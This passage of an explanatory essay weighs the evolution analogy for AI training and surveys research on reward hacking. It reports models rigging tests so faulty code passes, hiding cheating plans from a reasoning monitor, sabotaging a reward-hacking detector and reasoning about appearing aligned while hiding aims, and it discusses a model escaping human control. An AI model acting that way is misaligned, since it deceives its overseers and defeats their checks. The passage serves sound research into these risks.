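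This changes what the contraception example shows. Pope argues that ancient and modern people are separate training runs of a similar system on different data. Nobody now alive learned anything on the savannah, and a child who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. The usual account, which he rejects, is that evolution trained people on the savannah and that they now behave differently in the modern world, as the door-seeking agent does when the doors turn blue.

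Pope uses the same two levels to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. Human culture preserved some of what people learned, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than the genes. AI developers do not run a billion learning steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the learning procedure, so Pope sees no reason to expect either the same leap in ability or the same gap between target and values.

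*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is too strict, because ignoring every precedent whose mechanism we understand and do not find in AI would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope can answer that understanding a mechanism is what lets us judge whether a precedent applies. That answer depends on his explanation of the mismatch in people, and it fails if the mismatch had a more general cause, such as the fact that selection acts on results and not on reasons.

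There is also a gap between what drives learning within a lifetime and what the learner comes to want. The brain's reward system strengthens whatever led to reward, but most people don't end up wanting reward as such. Few would press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love. Careful design would not remove every surprise either. If an engineer, instead of evolution, had given early humans a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, each for a sensible reason, the engineer would still have been surprised by fizzy drinks and by people who explore imaginary worlds at home.

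Still, the gap looks smaller on this comparison. People's values are usually clearly connected to what they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a world without dogs after becoming rich. If this is the right parallel, developers should expect a model's aims to resemble what they rewarded, with partly predictable distortions.

Pope's objection to the savannah story applies less well to chatbots, because people keep learning all their lives, whereas developers usually release a language model with its weights fixed. The model then meets situations that were not in its training and cannot adjust its weights to them. Human behaviour may be poor evidence about how a trained system acts in new surroundings, but a chatbot is such a system. However, developers can test a model in thousands of artificial situations before release and retrain it if they dislike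 the results, which evolution never did. These tests are least informative about situations that nobody can stage convincingly, such as one in which a model really could escape human control.

### Which uses of the analogy survive

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, separates the comparison into parts in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about everything a human mind can.) According to Byrnes, the full analogy has three ingredients:

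- *Outer and inner.* People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner one, the trained model.
- *The outer algorithm as lead designer.* The search does the real design work, and people do not understand what it has produced.
- *The inner algorithm as the AGI.* The finished model is intelligent by itself, and answers questions without any further help from the outer algorithm.

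Byrnes accepts any two of these but doubts that all three will hold at once. If the second fails, the search only tunes a few settings in a program that people designed, as developers often do when they try different learning rates. If the third fails, the system keeps learning while it works, as people do. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably work this way, and compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to the trained model, with the engineers in the role of evolution.

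His main reason is that automatic search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, like those that recognise a lorry in a photograph. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few general principles that people can understand.

This is a forecast about AGI, and more of the analogy applies to present chatbots than the title suggests. Gradient descent found the circuits in a language model, people are still struggling to understand them, and the weights stay fixed while the model answers. Byrnes granted that an automatic search had found something that resembles a learning algorithm in GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, though he doubted that it was the right type for AGI. He also expects that giving a system the right aims will be hard under either comparison, so dropping evolution as the model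 of AI development is not in itself a reason for optimism.

### Motives as competing variants

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), published by Redwood Research, uses the idea of selection without drawing on human history. It treats a model's behaviour as the joint product of many internal patterns, some of which work as motives. A motive gains influence when it causes behaviour that gets it selected. Its final influence also depends on how likely it was before selection acted.

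Suppose that two motives compete in a chatbot. One is to help the user and the other is to win the rater's approval. At the start the odds are 1 to 9 against approval-seeking. Raters score replies, and approval-seeking earns 0.9 per round on average while helpfulness earns 0.8. If each round multiplies a motive's influence by its score, the odds after $n$ rounds are

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^n .$$

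The fraction in brackets is 1.125, and the rarer motive overtakes the common one in round 19. The outcome is very different if the scores are close or equal:

| Rounds | Share of the rarer motive, scores 0.9 and 0.8 | Scores 0.81 and 0.80 | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 54% | 12% | 10% |
| 40 | 93% | 15% | 10% |

If the rarer motive scores 0.81 and the more common one scores 0.80, the rarer motive needs 177 rounds to become as common as the other. If their scores are equal, it never catches up, and the starting odds decide the result. Ties are probably common, because a helpful chatbot and an approval-seeking one both agree with a user who is right. Only cases in which the user is wrong can distinguish them.

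Mallen and Shlegeris use the model to compare several kinds of motive that would do well in training. A system might want reward itself. It might want something else in the long run and behave well to keep its influence, which is the deceptive case that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Or it might have a set of urges that together produce high-scoring behaviour although none of them aims at the score, as with the squirrel. The motives that developers intended do less well in training wherever the reward differs from what the developers wanted. All these motives could score about equally well, and in that case the one to expect depends on how likely each was before training favoured any of them.

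Pretraining is an obvious source of those odds. On this account, Tice and colleagues changed them by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text, and later training did not favour either motive strongly enough to cancel the change.

This account avoids Pope's objection about genes and brains, because it applies to any process that strengthens what produced good behaviour. But it has other weaknesses. A network need not contain separate motives that strengthen or weaken as wholes, and two motives that share weights will strengthen together. Ordinary gradient steps also favour a rare variant more slowly than multiplication does, as the comparison of replies with a population showed. The most serious weakness is that nobody has measured the starting odds of a motive in a large model, so any result can be explained by choosing the odds after seeing it.

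The account also assumes that scoring goes wrong only to the extent that the reward is flawed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this flaw mathematically, with an evaluator that selects the variant closest to a mistaken target. Learning and search then move behaviour towards that target as well. Suppose the right value of a trait is 10, the evaluator's target is 12, and the system starts at 0. The score and the real result improve together until the trait reaches 10. From 10 to 12, the score keeps rising while the result gets worse, and a faster learner just reaches 12 sooner.

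Two other theoretical papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to selection among whole systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to the reproductive success a system gets from its real ability, selection will favour both ability and deception. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most of the simulated populations that had to pass alignment tests ended up with deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. Improving the evaluators and adapting the tests worked only in combination. Both papers assume that deception varies, is heritable and gives an advantage, and they leave open whether this holds for real language models.

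### Cheating in tests and in training

The most direct evidence comes from *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a reasoning model that OpenAI trained on programming tasks. The model found ways to end or skip the tests so that faulty code passed, and these tricks became widespread during training. When the researchers also penalised the model for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

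That is close to selection in the ordinary sense, because the trick appeared, earned reward, and spread. The penalty then acted on what the model wrote rather than on why it cheated, so the cheating survived in a form the penalty didn't cover.

Finished models cheat too. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research engineering tasks. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its tricks was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. However, most of the newer models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested seldom took forbidden shortcuts.

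These figures are consistent with training having selected for cheating, but METR did not have access to o3's training. A model might instead cheat because the prompt told it to get the best possible score. To show that past reward is the cause, researchers need to track the cheating through training, as Baker and colleagues did.

Reward hacking also supports a different worry from the one about contraception. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *outer alignment*, where the training objective matches what developers intend, from *inner alignment*, where the model's own objective matches the training objective. A model that rigs its tests is still optimizing for its score, whereas people who use contraception neglect reproductive success, the score that selection acted on. Reward hacking is therefore good evidence that training can reward the wrong thing, but little evidence that a model will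 learn an objective other than the one training rewards.

Traits that spread beyond the rewarded task are closer to the evolutionary case. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied such traits in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about possible tricks, mainly through documents describing them, and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, other bad behaviour also increased, although nobody had rewarded it. When asked to help with a program for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

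The cheating was an adaptation, and the sabotage was a by-product. The caving that OLMo 3 picked up in Blank and colleagues' study is a milder case. Fine-tuning on examples can also produce by-products, even without a reward. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class.

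MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a similar change, telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Training rewarded almost the same actions with or without the change, and the side effects depended on what those actions implied about the model.

A simple selection story, in which reward strengthens only the rewarded action, cannot explain this result. A much better explanation is that the model learned from human writing that someone who cheats against orders, unlike someone who cheats with permission, is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways. Mallen and Shlegeris's model is also consistent with the result. The motives for cheating without permission are mostly bad, and rewarding the cheating strengthens them. When cheating is permitted, ordinary obedience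 can also lead to it, so the reward can strengthen obedience instead. But this explanation was easy to construct once the result was known, and it depends on the explanation from human writing for how likely each motive is at the start.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) had a model write solutions under a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model cheated more afterwards, even though every outcome it had learned from was honest. The remaining solutions contained more reasoning about how one might cheat, and training strengthened that reasoning along with the honest results. Predicting a model's aims from what training selected therefore requires looking at the reasoning as well as the final answers.

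A proper test would set the odds that a model links cheating with other misconduct before rewarding it for a trick. Researchers could take several versions of a base model that differ only in how their pretraining text portrays people who cheat, and measure how often each version continues a story about a cheat with some other misdeed. They could then give all the versions the same reward for the same trick. If sabotage increases most in the versions whose stories linked it most closely to cheating, the starting odds would have predicted the side effects. If it increases equally in all of them, the cause must be the reward or something else the versions share.
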